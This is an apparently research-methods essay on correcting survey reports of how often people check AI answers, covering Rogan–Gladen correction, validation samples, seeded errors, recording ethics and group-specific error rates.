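Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result. If a survey has a specificity of 70%, false reports alone should produce a rate of 30% when nobody checks. A reported rate of 20% would give a negative corrected rate, which usually means that the assumed specificity is wrong for the people surveyed. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, advise researchers who try a range of values to discard any combination that gives an impossible result.

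An observed rate can set a minimum for a classifier's specificity when nobody has published its error rates. Anthropic's classifier found fact-checking in 8.7% of conversations. If it does better than chance, its specificity must be at least 91.3%, because otherwise it would have flagged more than 8.7% of conversations. If its specificity were exactly 91.3%, the true rate of fact-checking would be zero.

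### Building a validation sample

Sensitivity and specificity have to come from somewhere, and the best source is a validation sample, a smaller group whose checking researchers measure more carefully. For a survey about checking AI answers, they could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the definition and the unit. The definition could be "compared a claim in the answer with a source outside the AI system", and the unit one answer. AI-delegated checks need their own category, since many of the students whom Li and colleagues interviewed relied on them.
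2. Ask a random selection of the survey's respondents to record their whole browser or screen for a week.
3. Pick answers at random from the recordings, including answers with no sign of a check, and ask the survey's own question about each one soon afterwards.
4. Ask separately about checks on a phone, in a book or with another person.
5. Have two people classify each recording without knowing what the participant reported, and settle their disagreements.
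6. Publish the two-by-two table.

Asking soon afterwards helps people remember. Ochoa and Revilla (2022), in *Willingness to participate in in-the-moment surveys triggered by online behaviors*, studied surveys that start when tracking software detects a particular online activity. But people will probably answer more accurately after ten minutes than after a month, so the error rates only apply to a survey that asks equally soon. They also can't correct a vague answer such as "often". (Repeated questions may themselves prompt checks, which a silent control group would reveal.)

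Suppose the validation sample covers 200 answers:

| | Really checked | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as checked | 76 | 36 | 112 |
| Not reported as checked | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The sensitivity is 76 out of 80, or 95%, and the specificity is 84 out of 120, or 70%. If the main survey covers 1,000 other answers and gives a reported rate of 60%, the corrected rate is 46%, with a margin of about 9 points either way. Surveying ten times as many answers would only reduce the margin to about 8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 validated ones. (These margins treat answers as independent. If each person supplies several, the true margins are wider.)

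A corrected rate can depend heavily on a few validation cases, as an example from Edwards and colleagues shows. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate. The specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. With no false positives, the corrected rate would be 5.7%, and with two it would be below zero. A study of checking has the same problem when checks are rare, so its validation sample needs plenty of unchecked answers.

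In the example with 200 answers, the researchers also have a direct estimate, since 40% of the validated answers were really checked. Its margin is about 7 points, which is better than the corrected survey. If the 200 are a random sample of the answers the survey covers, researchers can do better still by combining the two. Fiedler describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the true rate in the validation sample and adjusts it for the difference in reported rates:

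40% + 0.53 × (60% − 56%) ≈ 42%

The 56% is the reported rate in the validation sample, and the method uses the multiplier (here 0.53) that makes the result most precise. The margin falls to about 5.5 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful when the validation sample isn't random, because it uses only how accurately people report, not how often they check.

Researchers with thousands of recordings may want an AI system to classify them, but its labels need correcting too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to this problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, reports the counts needed for this correction. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these error rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. They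 note that this assumes the same error rates across all the pairs.

### Existing studies that come close

Media researchers have compared survey answers with records for years. Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2020) compared people's estimates of their time on Facebook with the company's server logs, so that researchers without access to the logs could choose better survey questions. Wenz, Keusch and Bach (2024), in *Measuring Smartphone Use*, compared survey answers with data collected from smartphones. The Rogan–Gladen formula applies to yes-or-no measures, so it can't be used to correct amounts such as time.

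No published study seems to have corrected a rate of checking AI answers this way. Villavicencio and colleagues collected the necessary data but didn't publish the two-by-two table.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives both self-reported and logged rates of AI use, though not of checking. The researchers asked workers on Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of the 504 people asked directly, 11.3% said yes, and a list experiment gave a similar 14.2%. The researchers also obtained ChatGPT histories and Prolific records from 408 other workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these, 68.4% had used it on a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions.

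About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users resembled the 408, and nobody else ever used AI on a study, 43% of the sample should have said yes. Only 11.3% did, so the self-reports' sensitivity would be at most 26%.

That would be severe underreporting, but there are other explanations. The 408 workers averaged more than 1,700 submissions each, which allowed many opportunities both for them to use ChatGPT at least once and for the AI classifier to raise a false alarm. Suppose a worker chatted with ChatGPT about other things during 20 submissions, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of such cases. There is a 64% chance that it flags at least one and so counts her as having used AI on a study. Asking the 408 the survey's question as well would have produced a two-by-two table of self-reported and observed use for the same people.

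In the same study, the lead author alone coded the 100 submissions used to test the classifier. That sample contained too few studies that visibly prohibited AI to test how well the classifier recognised a prohibition, so the researchers reviewed all 73 AI-assisted submissions it had flagged for a prohibition and confirmed 61. Because this review covered only flagged submissions, it could not show how many prohibitions the classifier had missed.

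### What seeded errors add

A recording can show that someone opened a source, but not whether she looked at it critically. To help find out, researchers can put a deliberate mistake, called a seeded error, in an AI answer. If the mistake is a wrong dose, for example, and she points it out and gives the right one, she has scrutinised the answer effectively, even if the log doesn't show her opening a source.

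A missed error is much harder to interpret, because the person may have checked the answer and still accepted it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot's mistakes were also common in search results. People who opened more non-AI pages were not measurably better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

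The share of seeded errors that people catch is therefore a measure of checking with low sensitivity, and the same formula applies. Suppose people catch 30% of the seeded errors. If a check exposes a mistake half the time, and nobody catches one without checking, they checked 60% of these answers. If they also reject 10% of unchecked wrong answers on a hunch, the figure falls to

(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 50%

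Asking people to say what is wrong with an answer would remove most hunches. But the result would still apply only to wrong answers, which people may check more often than right ones if the mistakes look suspicious.

### The ethics of planting errors and recording people

Seeded errors can mislead people after a study ends. Someone who took part in the medical experiment could go home with a false belief about an allergy drug, so researchers should tell participants which answers were wrong and give them the right ones. Planting a mistake in someone's real work without telling her is much harder to justify, because she might act on it before the researchers can correct it. Researchers could instead have experts look for mistakes the chatbot made by itself in the answers people received, then see which ones people caught.

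A recording of a whole browser can contain health worries, bank pages and messages from people who never agreed to take part. Yazan and colleagues, who had approval from a university ethics committee, limited this intrusion by tracking participants only from the first question to the last and showing them the recorded web addresses. A week of recording at home would need stronger protection, such as a pause button and a chance to delete material before sharing it. The recording should show where material was deleted, or a coder may conclude that a participant never checked an answer when the check was deleted.

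Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues (2022), in *To track or not to track*, found that explaining the aims and methods of data collection was especially important for addressing people's concerns about tracking, followed by privacy and control. Explaining the aims conflicts with hiding that a study is about checking, which researchers do so that participants behave naturally. One compromise is to tell participants exactly what the software records and that the researchers will explain part of the purpose afterwards.

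Keeping participants anonymous is also difficult, because a validation study has to match each person's report with a recording. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between participants and their donated ChatGPT histories, which protected their identities but meant that participants couldn't have their histories deleted later. Voncken's master's thesis (2025) compared surveys about ChatGPT with donated logs without linking individuals, which makes a two-by-two table impossible. Researchers who need that table could keep the link until they have matched the reports with the recordings, let people withdraw until then, and destroy the link afterwards.

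### Who agrees to be recorded

People who let researchers record their browsing may differ from other people. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if they only check more often, but it fails if they also report more accurately. Suppose volunteers have a specificity of 70% but everyone else has 60%. Applying the volunteers' figure to a survey of everyone else would give a checking rate of 46% when the true rate is 36%.

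Sehgal and colleagues compared the 425 people who shared their Prolific records with the 342 who didn't, and found almost identical ChatGPT use. This suggests that the last stage of the study added little selection. But all 767 had already donated their ChatGPT histories in an earlier study, for which 2,884 people had met the requirements on ChatGPT use, so most of the selection could have happened in that earlier study.

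When researchers know something about the people who refuse, they can give extra weight to similar people who agree. In the HIV study, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the test, and they differed from the rest in age, education and other ways. Weighting for these differences changed the corrected estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a related method for 237 people who donated their chat logs. It first modelled who was likely to donate, then used that model to adjust the results. Donors were more likely to be single and disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot. (The paper's text and a table caption disagree about whether heavier users were more or less likely to donate.)

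Weighting can't fix differences that nobody measured. In a study of checking, it would help to ask everyone the survey question before asking for permission to record. The researchers could then include reported checking in the weights, because they would have it even for people who refused to be recorded. They still wouldn't know how accurate those people's reports were.

### Error rates that don't transfer

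Error rates can also differ between groups and tasks, which is especially dangerous when researchers compare them. Suppose that novices check 30% of answers and experts 40%. Both groups report 90% of their real checks, but specificity is 60% among novices and 90% among experts. If the researchers use the average specificity of 75% for both groups, they get the following:

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
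| True rate | 30% | 40% |
| Reported rate | 55% | 42% |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 75% | 46% | 26% |
| Corrected with each group's own specificity | 30% | 40% |

The uncorrected reports wrongly put novices 13 points ahead, and the shared correction increases this to 20 points. Fiedler found a real case of this when comparing the accuracy of two AI models. An AI judge graded one model's answers less reliably than the other's, and a shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

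The remedy is a separate validation sample for each group or type of task. Researchers who can't afford that can use a range of plausible error rates for each group. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of industrial monitoring, did this for human reviewers who classified recordings of machines. It assumed false-positive rates of 5–10% for groups of clear recordings and 15–30% for a group with many difficult ones. The rate had been about 58% in a test on the hardest cases, and applying that figure to every recording would have badly distorted the results. A survey about recipes could be distorted in the same way if it were corrected with error rates measured on hard medical questions.

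For the survey with a reported rate of 60% and a sensitivity of 95%, specificities from 60% to 75% give true rates from 36% to 50%. That range is easier to defend than a single figure of 46%.

### When the recording is wrong too

The coded recordings aren't a perfect standard either. In the example with 200 answers, people reported 36 checks that the recordings didn't show, and some of those could have been real checks on a phone. Moving these answers to the "really checked" column changes both error rates, and with them the corrected survey rate:

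| Unrecorded checks that were real | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 36 | 95% | 70% | 46% |
| 12 of the 36 | 96% | 78% | 51% |
| All 36 | 97% | 100% | 62% |

People's replies about their phones can narrow this range, but these replies are also self-reports. Researchers could ask for supporting evidence, such as a phone's browser history for the hour after the AI's answer.

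Another approach allows for error in both measures. *Estimating measurement quality in digital trace data and surveys* (2024) used surveys and phone data to examine five kinds of smartphone use in a German panel, including calls, photos and browsing. If people who report more calls also have more logged calls, both measures probably reflect real differences in calling. If people who report many calls also report many photos, but their phone data show no such pattern, the survey method itself is probably responsible. A statistical model can use these patterns to estimate the quality of each measure. Researchers could measure several acts of checking in the same two ways, such as opening links, searching the web and testing code. But because the method relies on differences between people, it wouldn't detect an exaggeration that everyone shared.
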